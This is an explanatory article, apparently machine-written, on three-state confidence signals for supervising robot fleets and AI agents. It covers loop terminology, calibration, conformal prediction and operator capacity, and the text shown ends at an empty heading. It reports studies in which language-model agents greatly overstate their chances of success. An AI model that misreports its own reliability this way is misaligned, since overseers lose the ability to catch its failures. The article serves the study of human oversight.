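# Three-state confidence signals for supervising autonomous systems, and matching alerts to operator capacity

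## What the three states mean and what the supervisor does

A three-state confidence signal is a label that an autonomous system attaches to each of its decisions to show its supervisor which ones need attention. The system carries out a decision labelled *act* without consulting anyone. For a decision labelled *uncertain*, it proposes an action and requests a check. For a decision labelled *defer*, it has too little confidence in any proposal, so a person must decide. Designers use these signals where one person oversees more machines or software processes than anyone could watch continuously. The signals work only while that person can handle the flagged decisions.

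The system chooses among the three states using a confidence score, an estimate of how likely its preferred action is to be right. The state is "act" if the score is at or above an upper threshold, "defer" if it is below a lower threshold, and "uncertain" otherwise.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the supervisor's position come from control engineering. In a control loop, sensors report a machine's state to a controller, which sends commands to the machine's actuators, and the sensors report the result. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) finds the phrase "human in the loop" as early as 1965, in M. J. Pedelty's review of artificial intelligence for NASA. Pedelty sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without.

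The idea of a supervisor who is neither driving the machine nor absent draws on the work of the engineer Thomas Sheridan. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles at different degrees of automation. Sheridan called the middle ground supervisory control. The vehicle's own computer runs it for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally takes over or reprograms it. According to the National Academies' *Supervisory Control Systems*, the operator is responsible for the whole system, adjusts it occasionally, serves as the backup when a component fails, and has to step in rarely and at unpredictable moments.

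Three positions have since become standard. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, define them by who has to do what before the machine moves:

- With a human **in the loop**, the system takes no action until a person approves it. Hobbs and Li think this suits discrete decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory.
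- With a human **on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person receives status updates and can guide, override or stop it. This suits work that moves too fast for case-by-case approval, or that does not need it.
- With the human **out of the loop**, the system acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance. This may suit a machine that cannot communicate regularly with an operator.

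*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software that writes and tests other software, describes the middle position in more detail. The person on the loop authorises in advance a range of reversible actions with limited consequences, can veto or halt them in real time, and audits a sample afterwards.

### What the loop words hide

These definitions are looser than they look. DiNapoli's main complaint is that a person's position depends on how one defines the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, because the driver steers and decides when to switch the system on. If the process is keeping speed and distance, the same driver is on the loop. DiNapoli also objects that the phrase "in the loop" sets no minimum quality for the human contribution, draws attention away from the people who made earlier choices, and frames the relation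 between human and machine poorly. He proposes, for military targeting only, dropping the term and asking how much meaningful control people have.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that "in the loop" is ambiguous. A colleague who keeps you in the loop gives you information, usually without expecting you to act on it, whereas a control loop carries commands. A vendor who promises a human in the loop can therefore leave open whether that human controls the outcome or only hears about it, a practice Wilson and colleagues compare to greenwashing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) distinguishes three traditions behind the phrase, in which the human prevents harm (aviation), authorises consequential acts (weapons) or supplies training data (machine learning).

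Wilson and colleagues argue that most decision systems have no loop, because the outcome of a benefits decision, for example, does not routinely flow back to the sources of the data. They exempt robotics, where remote supervision has always been part of the design and there is a real return path. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) goes further and models oversight in general as a control loop, in which the overseer monitors, decides and intervenes, and then monitors the effect. DiNapoli's point about drawing the loop applies more clearly to a fleet of robots, because an operator who approves a robot's entry into a room is in the loop for the entry but on the loop for the robot's wheel movements.

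The best available fix is to apply "in the loop" and "on the loop" to one specified decision and then ask a causal question. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, ask whether the process would produce an outcome if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If it would, but the person could have changed the outcome, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. Baum and Laux place the break between levels 5 and 6 of a well-known scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. On the scale this is one more step towards autonomy, but the human's silence stops the action at level 5 and allows it at level 6.

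Baum and Laux distinguish being in the right causal position to supervise from supervising effectively, which also requires the information, capacity and authority to use that position. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies this distinction and concludes that a gate someone opens as a matter of routine provides no oversight. The causal test therefore answers the complaint about the vocabulary by settling who controls what by default, but it doesn't resolve DiNapoli's worry about quality.

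### The three states, defined

In an invented example, one operator supervises 40 robots that patrol an industrial plant, reading gauges, photographing pipework and finding their way round obstructions. Each robot makes 30 graded decisions an hour, so the fleet makes 1,200. Of these, 1,128 (94%) are graded act, 60 (5%) uncertain and 12 (1%) defer.

| | Act | Uncertain | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Carries out its preferred action | Proposes its preferred action and flags it for a check | Takes a holding position |
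| What the operator is asked | Nothing | To confirm, correct or reject the proposal | To decide what happens next |
| How long there is to answer | No answer is due; the operator can intervene while the action is still reversible | A stated window, set by how long the check can wait | As long as the holding position stays safe and tolerable |
| What happens without an answer | The action goes ahead | The stated default takes effect | The system keeps holding, and the alert passes to someone else |

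Suppose a robot reads a gauge clearly, so it is in the "act" state and logs the value. At the next gauge, glare covers part of the dial. The robot's best reading is 4.2 bar, with a score between the two thresholds, so it sends the picture and the reading to the operator and continues its round. If nobody replies before the response window closes, it logs the reading as unverified and photographs the gauge again on the next pass. Further on, a fallen cable tray blocks the walkway, and no route scores above the lower threshold. The robot stops clear of the walkway and waits for a person.

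By Baum and Laux's test, the operator is on the loop for the first two decisions and in the loop for the third, so the same person is a switch for 1,188 decisions an hour and a gate for 12. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats these as separate roles with different authority and timescales. Baum and Laux consider it a design problem in itself when one person holds both.

In the uncertain state, the outcome depends mostly on the default on timeout, which is what the system does when an alert goes unanswered. This default need not be the preferred action. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for software agents, ties the consequence of a confidence score to the stakes: a low-confidence classification may trigger a request for more evidence, an uncertain but reversible summary may proceed with a warning, and a low-confidence financial transfer must not proceed. The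 same reasoning applies to the robots, because logging a doubtful reading as unverified is easy to undo, while closing a valve in response to it may not be.

If an uncertain decision waits by default until someone answers, an operator who falls behind will bring robots to a halt one after another. Designers sometimes choose this default, which seems cautious. If the default is to go ahead, unchecked actions get through when the operator falls behind. Either default may be right for a given decision, but the designer has to choose one and the operator has to know which it is.

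Holding can also cause problems. A robot can wait for some time beside a walkway, but not in front of a fire door. When Waymo's driverless cars stopped at dead traffic lights during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, they obstructed the streets. The designer therefore needs to specify where and how the machine stops in the defer state, and how long it can acceptably stay there.

### A different scheme that also has three bands

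Many automated systems already use two thresholds to create three bands, a scheme easily confused with act, uncertain and defer. A payment filter, for example, may estimate the probability that a transaction is fraudulent, then block the payment if the probability is above 0.95, allow it if below 0.05, and send everything in between to a reviewer. This filter has two automatic bands and one kind of human review, while the act, uncertain and defer scheme has one automatic band and two kinds of request to a human.

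The difference lies in what the number measures. The filter's score is the probability *p* that the answer is yes, so a score near zero means great confidence in no. The ladder's score is confidence in whichever answer the system prefers. For a yes-or-no question that is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, which amounts to folding the filter's scale in half at 0.5. With an upper threshold of 0.9 and a lower threshold of 0.65, say, the bands fall out as follows:

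- *p* of at least 0.9, or at most 0.1: act, by carrying out the yes or the no.
- *p* strictly between 0.35 and 0.65: defer.
- *p* in either of the two strips that remain: uncertain.

The three-state signal treats both ends of the filter's scale as act and divides the filter's single review band into the other two states. On a yes-or-no question, the folded score is never below 0.5, so a system with its lower threshold set at 0.4 never defers.

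An engineer who confuses the two schemes and reuses the filter's code for the robots will attach an automatic outcome to the bottom band, where the robot has no action worth trusting. Raising the filter's lower threshold produces more automatic noes and less work for reviewers, whereas raising the ladder's lower threshold turns checks into handovers. The total number of alerts on the ladder stays the same, because only the upper threshold determines how many decisions reach the operator.

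Traffic-light displays can also lead people to confuse confidence with severity. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) describes an on-the-loop interface with a green, yellow and red indicator that tracks the share of a herd with their heads up in alarm. The software's confidence is shown elsewhere on the screen. The system leaves an animal out of the calculation when the classifier's confidence in it drops below 0.5, and if every animal in view is left out, it warns the operator that the model is performing poorly. Showing the two separately is sensible because a robot can be almost certain that a pipe is leaking badly, which makes the case red for severity and "act" for confidence.

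### What a third state adds to an alarm

A two-state system either acts or asks a human for help, much as a simple alarm is either on or off. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) cites an example from Ren and colleagues (2023), a robot planner that asks for help whenever more than one action remains plausible. This rule is clear, but it doesn't distinguish cases where one plausible action is strongly favoured from cases where none is.

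In the plant, a two-state rule with the same upper threshold would give the operator 72 identical alerts an hour. In 60 of them, the robot has a proposal and a default, and can manage for a while without help. In the other 12, the robot has stopped. The operator would have to open an alert to find out which kind it was, and a stopped robot might wait behind several doubtful gauge readings. With the third state, the operator can tell them apart without opening them and handle urgent handovers before checks that can wait.

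The gain depends on correct labels. If a robot labels a decision "uncertain" when it should have been "defer", and the supervisor doesn't answer the alert, the robot takes an action that nobody should have trusted. A robot that is wrong with high confidence raises neither kind of alert, no matter how many states the designer provides.

The parts of the scheme are old. C. K. Chow, working on character recognition, let the machine reject patterns it could not classify confidently enough, and in 1970 he analysed how errors fall as rejections rise. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) credits the modern "defer to human" option to his 1957 paper. Yiyu Yao's theory of three-way decisions, from around 2010, adds a region of non-commitment between acceptance and rejection, so it resembles the payment filter more than the ladder. In research on warnings, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988)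 introduced the likelihood alarm, which has several levels to show how likely the danger is to be real. Like the third state, it was meant to help operators divide their attention, but its levels grade an event in the world, while the ladder grades the system's own choice.

Chow's option does not account for how many rejected cases a person can handle. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* still assigns abstention a reward of zero in every context, so the hundredth handover in an hour receives the same reward as the first.

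## Producing a confidence score that can be trusted

The two thresholds can sort decisions only as well as the score they apply to. Few systems directly compute the probability that the preferred action is right, so designers either use a stand-in that the system already produces or train an extra component to estimate that probability.

### Where the number comes from

The easiest confidence score to obtain is the softmax output of a neural network that classifies images. The network's last layer computes one raw number for each possible answer, and the softmax function converts these into positive values that add up to one. If the robot's gauge reader assigns 0.83 to "4.2 bar", the designer can use 0.83 as the confidence without further computation. This value measures how highly the network scores the answer relative to the other possible answers, and it is often well above the fraction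 of such answers that are correct. An engineer can correct part of the excess with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw numbers by one constant fitted to held-out data. Temperature scaling takes very little computation, but it cannot identify the inputs on which the network is overconfident.

A second network can read the classifier's internal features and learn to output a value near one when the classifier is right and near zero when it is wrong. Training it requires examples of the classifier's successes and failures, but running it takes little computing time. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested this with 16 engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, who labelled images alongside two classifiers. Both classifiers were right 80% of the time, but one requested help based on its class probability and the other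 based on a trained second network. In the first round, with eight participants and 50 images a session, people let through an average of 4.75 machine errors with the class probability and 2.37 with the trained score. With the trained score, they also took over unnecessarily less often (4.1 times, compared with 9.37), and team accuracy was 95% rather than 90%. Participants saw the confidence values as well as the requests for help, so the study cannot show whether the improvement came from better-timed requests or a more informative display. They also looked at every image, which would be impossible for someone supervising 40 robots.

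An ensemble measures how much the answer depends on random variation in training. The engineer trains several networks, runs them all on the same input and counts how many agree. The computation required grows with the number of networks. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by running a single network repeatedly with random units switched off. This avoids the extra training but not the extra running time. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built an ensemble from one language model by varying the examples in its prompt 20 times. This took 20 times the computation, and in some scenarios none of the 20 runs chose the correct option, which therefore received a probability of zero. Agreement is weak evidence when the members make the same mistakes. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), a study of language models that debate questions before answering, records 586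 cases in which the models had unanimously agreed on the wrong answer.

For a robot that plans, the designer can simulate the plan many times and look at the spread of results. McGinley and Ahmed, in *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, describe a score based on this spread. The user sets a minimum acceptable result. The method divides the average surplus above that minimum by the average shortfall below it, then rescales the ratio to a bounded score. Suppose that in eight of ten simulated detours a robot returns with five minutes of battery to spare, and in the other two it runs out ten minutes short. The surplus averages 4 minutes over the ten runs and the shortfall 2, so the ratio is 2. If the two failures had been only one minute short, the ratio would be 20, although the success rate would still be 80%. The score therefore measures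 the margin of success, and a designer who wants a probability has to convert it. The simulations also take computing time, and the score assumes that the simulator is right. McGinley and Ahmed treat the validity of the model as a separate factor in confidence, for which their framework did not yet have a computable measure.

Lastly, a designer can prompt a language-model agent to state its chance of success as a percentage. A bare number requires only a few words of output, while a separate reviewing agent requires more. It is harder to say what the number measures, because the model generates it the same way as the rest of its text.

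### Calibration, with a worked example

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of decisions that turn out right. Of all decisions scored 0.8, a calibrated system gets 80% right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the decisions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and the share right in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of decisions:

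ECE = Σ (decisions in bin ÷ all decisions) × |share right − mean confidence|

Suppose someone checks all 1,200 decisions from one hour at the invented plant. A deferred decision counts as right if the robot's highest-scoring option would have been right.

| Bin | Decisions | Mean confidence | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (defer) | 12 | 0.50 | 3 (25%) | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
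| Middle (uncertain) | 60 | 0.80 | 42 (70%) | 0.10 | 0.0050 |
| High (act) | 1,128 | 0.99 | 1,105 (98%) | 0.01 | 0.0098 |

The robots made 23 unflagged errors in the hour, when a mean confidence of 0.99 implies about 11, yet the ECE is only about 0.017, which looks excellent. The large error in the bottom bin barely affects the ECE because so few decisions fall there. Anyone judging a three-state system should therefore ask for the figures for each bin, particularly those above the upper threshold. The ECE also depends on how the bins are drawn. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) reports both 0.0338 and 0.0413 for the same model on the same validation data, and attributes the first figure to a different binning procedure.

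To be useful, a confidence score must rank right decisions above wrong ones as well as be calibrated. A robot that is right 98% of the time and gives every decision a score of 0.98 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the operator find the wrong decisions. Researchers measure ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI with "poorly calibrated" confidence hurt human-AI teams in a simulated driving task. The study measured calibration with a variant of the AUROC, so its finding concerns ranking.

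Recalibration methods such as Platt scaling fit a curve that converts raw scores into observed success rates. If the curve always rises, the scores change but their order doesn't, so recalibration can correct overconfidence and still leave the operator unable to identify which decisions to check.

### Confidence stated by language-model agents

Recent measurements of these agents show both faults. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark and a second agent on the same model estimate whether each result was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average against a true rate of 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. Across all the methods they tried, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher,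 so an upper threshold of 0.7 would have graded most failures as "act". The AUROC of the second agent's estimates ranged from 0.51 to 0.58.

Kaddour and colleagues then changed the instruction from checking the work to finding bugs in it. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, while the cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT, the new prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad work equally, and Platt scaling achieved a much lower ECE of 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for failed work, which is what a supervisor needs, but the difference was not statistically significant with 100 tasks. Estimates made partway through a task were little help because they usually fell as the work went on, whether the task eventually succeeded or failed.

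Those models are several releases old, but a newer comparison shows the same pattern. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that every model tested overestimated its chances of success on command-line tasks before starting them, by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that stated confidence can be used for ranking but needs recalibration before it can be read as a probability.

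A trustworthy confidence score is hard to produce partly because a task has many steps. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right with probability 0.98, independently, finishes the whole task correctly only 67% of the time. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) argue in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* that methods designed for single answers fail on agents partly because errors compound in this way and external tools are unreliable. They fit a simple model to features of the agent's entire run and report better calibration and ranking than their baselines on eight benchmarks.

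*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) builds the correction into training. At each step the agent, based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, states its confidence *c* that it will complete the task. Once the outcome is known, the step earns a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. On average this reward is highest when *c* equals the true probability of success, so overstating and understating confidence both reduce it. In simulated household tasks, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

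On recorded runs, the AUROC for ranking rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments, but a predictor that used only the step number and output length did better in two of them. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained confidence still scored between 0.63 and 0.81. The score identified from the first step which tasks the agent was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing failed from successful attempts at the same task. A fleet operator could use such a score to decide which jobs to keep back, but should not rely on it to flag the moment a job goes wrong.

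### Ambiguity and novelty

A confidence score can be low because the input is ambiguous between two known answers, as when a gauge needle sits between two marks. An input can also be novel, meaning that it resembles nothing in the training data, as when a contractor installs a type of gauge that the robots were not trained on. Novelty often raises the score instead of lowering it.

A hypothetical classifier judges whether a valve is open from the angle of its lever. In training, closed valves had levers near 0° and open ones near 90°, so the classifier learned a boundary at 45°. It computes the probability of "open" as 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = (angle − 45) ÷ 10, which gives 0.5 at 45° and 0.989 at 90°. A robot then encounters a new kind of valve whose lever stands at 135°. Now z is 9 and the probability is 0.9999, higher than for any valve in the training data, although that data doesn't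 show whether such a valve is open. Confidence rises with distance from the boundary, and unfamiliar inputs can lie very far from it. Softmax has the same weakness with many classes, because it must divide a total probability of one among the classes the network was trained on.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes how one measurement can indicate both ambiguity and novelty. With a support vector machine, a classifier that also separates classes by a boundary, a very small distance from the boundary suggests ambiguity and an unusually large one suggests novelty. A single lower threshold catches only the ambiguous inputs. The defer state therefore often needs its own novelty detector, which compares the input with the training data and can override a high confidence score. In the plant, the robot would run this check first and apply the two thresholds only to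 inputs that pass. The detector has its own cut-off, and its false alarms add to the operator's handovers.

*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early design for search drones that combined the two checks. It would derive one of three conditions from the drone's video: confident, uncertain (a person may need to intervene) or no confidence (a person must). A separate analysis would compare the current weather, light and terrain with those in the training images. In the paper's example, a drone detects a possible victim in a river with a score of 0.43, above its detection threshold of 0.4. Normally it would start tracking and notify the operator. But the scene contains snow, which the training images lacked, so the drone asks permission first, and the operator can confirm, reject or request more pictures.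 A score between a lower alert threshold and the detection threshold produces only a low-priority alert. Abraham and colleagues had built some of the parts, including a weather classifier, but had not validated the whole system, so the paper provides a precedent for the design but no evidence that it performs well.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single preferred answer with a set of answers that remain plausible, and controls how often that set misses the right one. Ren and colleagues applied it to a robot that uses a language model to choose its next action from a short list. The procedure has four steps:

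1. Collect a calibration set of past cases with known right answers. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones.
2. For each case, compute a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer. The score is high where the model gave the right answer little credit.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate ε, sort the *N* scores from low to high, and take the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This is the quantile, *q*. With 400 cases and ε = 0.15, it is the 341st score.
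4. For each new case, keep every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − *q*.

If *q* is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of 0.3 or more. If it gives 0.48 to passing an obstacle on the left, 0.41 to passing it on the right and 0.11 to waiting, it keeps the first two.

The set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε. This coverage guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the new case and the calibration cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 ranks, so it falls among the lowest 341 with probability 341 ÷ 401, or just over 85%. Conformal prediction keeps this guarantee even when the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a poor score takes up more of the operator's time. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, which was markedly biased towards the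 options labelled D and E, the system still reached its target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

The probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so an unlucky set can give lower coverage. With 400 cases and ε = 0.15, the formula that Ren and colleagues use ensures coverage of only about 81% at 99% certainty for the particular set drawn, so they calibrate to a stricter level to make up the difference. Successive decisions also violate exchangeability, because each action changes what the robot meets next. Ren and colleagues handle this by treating a whole task as one case and scoring it by its least confident step. They also guarantee that the robot completes the task, but only on the assumption that the person always answers correctly.

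The three-state signal can use the set in more detail than Ren and colleagues' rule, which asks for help unless exactly one option remains. *Set-valued classification* (2021) notes that a plain refusal to answer covers both an empty set and a set with several options. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) also groups these cases, accepting only sets with one option and rejecting all others. The distinction matters to a supervisor because several remaining options point to ambiguity, while an empty set can point to novelty.

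| Options left | State | What the coverage guarantee leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One | Act | How many of these single options are wrong |
| Several | Uncertain, with the highest-scoring option as the proposal | Whether that proposal is right, and so whether it is a safe default on timeout |
| None | Defer | Whether the input is really novel |

A designer might also have the robot defer when nearly every option survives, since it then has no real basis for choosing among them. Some of the middle cases don't need to reach a person. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), a robot left with several options first has the team plan again in a different order, and calls the operator only after a set number of attempts.

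The last row works only with a suitable score. In *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025), the score measures how similar an input is to the known examples of each class, so an input unlike all of them produces an empty set. With softmax confidence, the set for the valve with the lever at 135° would contain exactly one option and be graded act. Softmax confidences for five options add up to one, so at least one is always 0.2 or higher, and the set can never be empty if the cut-off is 0.2 or lower.

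Nor does 95% coverage mean that 95% of the act decisions are right. With two possible answers, an empty set is always wrong and a set containing both is always right, so the remaining misses all fall on the single-option sets. If the overall miss rate is exactly ε,

error rate among single options = (ε − share of empty sets) ÷ share of single-option sets.

With more than two possible answers, larger sets can miss too, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the error rate among single-option sets. At the plant, ε = 0.05 allows 60 misses in 1,200 decisions. The 12 empty sets account for 12 of these, leaving at most 48 among the 1,128 act decisions, or 4.3%. On a difficult day when only 240 decisions leave a single option, the same 48 misses would be 20% of them, and the guarantee would still hold. Because empty sets count toward the allowed misses, they can also be reassuring. *Deep Weighted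 Averaging Classifiers* (2018) points out that if ε is 0.2 and 20% of the sets are empty, most of the remaining predictions are probably right.

The actual error rate may be far below the limit. Apart from the unanimous mistakes mentioned earlier, *From Debate to Decision* found only 2 cases in 4,158 where the conformal step left a single wrong answer at ε = 0.05. But a designer has to measure errors on labelled cases, because the share of decisions a system automates doesn't show how many of them are wrong. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) gives the extreme example of a classifier that always assigns 0.3 to the right answer and 0.7 to the wrong one. A cut-off of 0.5 leaves one option every time, so the system acts on every input and is always wrong. Errors also need to be measured for methods such as *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025),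 which keep the coverage guarantee while producing single-option sets more often. These methods reduce the number of alerts, but the guarantee doesn't separately limit errors among the extra decisions the system makes alone.

### Training a model to output "insufficient evidence"

Thresholds and conformal sets both work on the output of a finished model. Chandrasekaran instead trained a model to give deferral as one of its answers. The model reads a short text and outputs YES, NO or TBD ("to be decided"). The data came mainly from public collections of sentence pairs in which the first sentence supports the second (YES), contradicts it (NO) or leaves it open (TBD). For instance, "The manager approved one new project this quarter" does not establish that the manager approved all of them, so the label is TBD. The model was trained on about 419,000 examples and tested on 44,597.

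The model was right on 82.6% of the test cases. TBD was the hardest label. Of the 14,064 cases where TBD was the correct answer, the model answered YES or NO on 2,872 (20%), with a mean confidence of 0.74 for the false YES answers and 0.67 for the false NO answers. A final round of training on 323 difficult examples left the overall result unchanged but reduced errors made at a confidence of 0.85 or above from 5.6% to 4.9%.

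The comparison with other methods is weaker than it first appears. On macro F1, an average over the three labels that balances false alarms against misses, the model scored 0.825, while a version forced to answer YES or NO scored 0.495. The forced version could not get any TBD cases right, and those made up nearly a third of the test. A confidence threshold still helps a model that has learned to defer: when Chandrasekaran applied one to the three-way model and set aside the least confident 10% of cases, the score on the rest rose to 0.863. Chandrasekaran acknowledges that no test has shown whether learned deferral beats a separately trained two-answer model with a threshold.

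The TBD label also covers only the kinds of missing evidence that appear in the training data. Because TBD is just another known class, an unfamiliar input can still land far on the YES side of the boundary, as the valve did. For the robots, a learned "cannot read this gauge" output would suit recurring problems such as glare and condensation, and a novelty detector could flag the rest.

In *VeriOS*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that operates phones and computers to recognise when it should ask the user. These situations include missing information, several equally valid choices, and sensitive actions such as granting access to the user's location. An agent may be quite sure which button to press for a sensitive action and still need permission, so low confidence cannot be the only trigger for an alert. Existing models identified the type of situation correctly in 47% to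 61% of cases, and the trained agent did so in 80%. Some of that advantage presumably comes from training on examples from the same benchmark.

### When conditions change

Every calibration or coverage figure describes the mix of cases it was measured on. Suppose 95% of the plant's act decisions concern clean dials, which the robots read correctly 99% of the time, and 5% concern frosted ones, which they read correctly 80% of the time. Overall they are right 98% of the time. In a cold week half the dials are frosted. The robots read each kind of dial as accurately as before, but their overall accuracy falls to 89.5%, and errors among the 1,128 act decisions each hour rise from about 22 to 118. If the scores do not drop, the operator receives no additional alerts. The conformal guarantee also lapses, because the cases in a frosty week are not exchangeable with the calibration set.

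Harder tasks can have a similar effect. In *Blind Spots*, all the models gave lower estimates on a more difficult set of tasks, but their success rates fell further, so overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 points. The shift was small, and both sets consisted of command-line tasks. A designer can keep separate calibration sets for conditions known in advance, such as night or frost, but must monitor for other changes once the system is in use.

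Changing the model can make a confidence score less reliable than a change in the weather would. Before training his agents, Hathidara found that token entropy, a measure of how evenly a language model spreads its probability over possible next words, predicted success better than stated confidence did. After training, the relationship reversed in two of the three environments (AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.43), with entropy tending to be lower on steps that led to failure. Thresholds fitted to the old version would have sent the operator the wrong cases, so each model update calls for a new calibration set.

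## Working out how many alerts an operator can handle

At the invented plant, the two thresholds produce 72 decisions an hour for the operator, 60 checks and 12 handovers. Whether one person can handle them all depends on how long each kind takes, how much those times vary, and how unevenly the alerts arrive.

### Timing each kind of alert

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood studied people who each directed several simulated robots. They split the time a person spent on one robot into four parts: surveying the robots and picking one, recalling what it was doing and what went wrong, working out a solution, and entering the command. They found that with several robots, entering the command was a minor part of the total, so a designer who times only the clicks will miss most of the work.

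For a three-state signal, the four parts are noticing the alert, regaining the context, deciding and acting. Slow noticing delays the robot but takes up little of the operator's time, so it must be measured separately. The other three parts make up the handling time. In the example, a check takes 40 seconds: 12 to regain the context, 18 to decide and 10 to act. A handover takes 90 seconds (35, 40 and 15). It takes longer because the operator has to look round a blocked walkway instead of reading one dial.

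Software can record when an alert appears and when the operator opens and answers it, but not when the operator understands the situation. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tracked the cursor to tell which unmanned aircraft a person was working on, but they could not separate reorientation from the rest of the interaction. Reorientation time can be estimated indirectly by comparing the handling time of alerts that follow one from the same robot with that of alerts that follow one from a different robot.

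Timings should also cover easy and difficult hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration plans its workforce with a model of how long air traffic controllers spend on their tasks. The Transportation Research Board's *Air Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain* judged this model better than its predecessors because it accounts for the complexity of the traffic.

A capacity estimate needs the variation in interaction times as well as the mean, because more variation lengthens queues even when the mean stays the same. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, an interaction with one aircraft took 81.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 57.6 seconds. Motivation also affects how much operators can handle. Some of Olsen and Wood's paid volunteers put in the time without trying to work quickly, so the experimenters switched to races with cash prizes, and people then kept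 many more robots going. Staffing plans need timings from ordinary shifts, because a race only shows what people can do for a short time.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. Each robot takes up a fraction of the person's time equal to interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time), and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

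fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Each robot at the plant raises 1.8 alerts an hour, or one every 2,000 seconds, and the average alert takes the operator 48.3 seconds. Fan-out, the fleet size at which alerts would fill all of the operator's time, is therefore 2,000 ÷ 48.3, or about 41 robots. With the plant's 40 robots, utilisation, the share of the operator's time that alerts take up, is already 97%, so a fan-out of 41 doesn't mean that one operator can manage them.

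Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random, gave them random goals and timed how long they kept making progress. The results were too high, because real users redirected robots before the robots reached a dead end and set short, easy goals for robots they did not trust. Olsen and Wood then switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command, and defined fan-out as activity time divided by interaction time.

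In their races, eight people searched mazes for ten targets with 18 robots available. People kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at obstacles, 2.9 when they could bounce off them, and 5.1 when they could plan a short way ahead. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the average for the robots that could plan ahead rose to 9.1. A smaller screen that required scrolling raised the computed effort per interaction by 25% to 46%. A fan-out figure therefore applies only to a particular combination of robot, task and interface.

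The evidence for the formula is indirect, since Olsen and Wood could not observe interaction time and computed it from the other two quantities. They expected all three kinds of robot to give the same result if the interface was the same. The results matched within statistical error on the large screen, but on the small screen the simplest robots differed from the others. Interaction time also seems to grow with the number of robots. When Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots, people kept 4.4 active instead of 1.6, and the computed interaction time rose from 2.5 to 3.5, which is consistent with the extra monitoring and switching. Timings from a trial with five robots may therefore be too short for a fleet of 40.

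### Adding the time robots spend waiting

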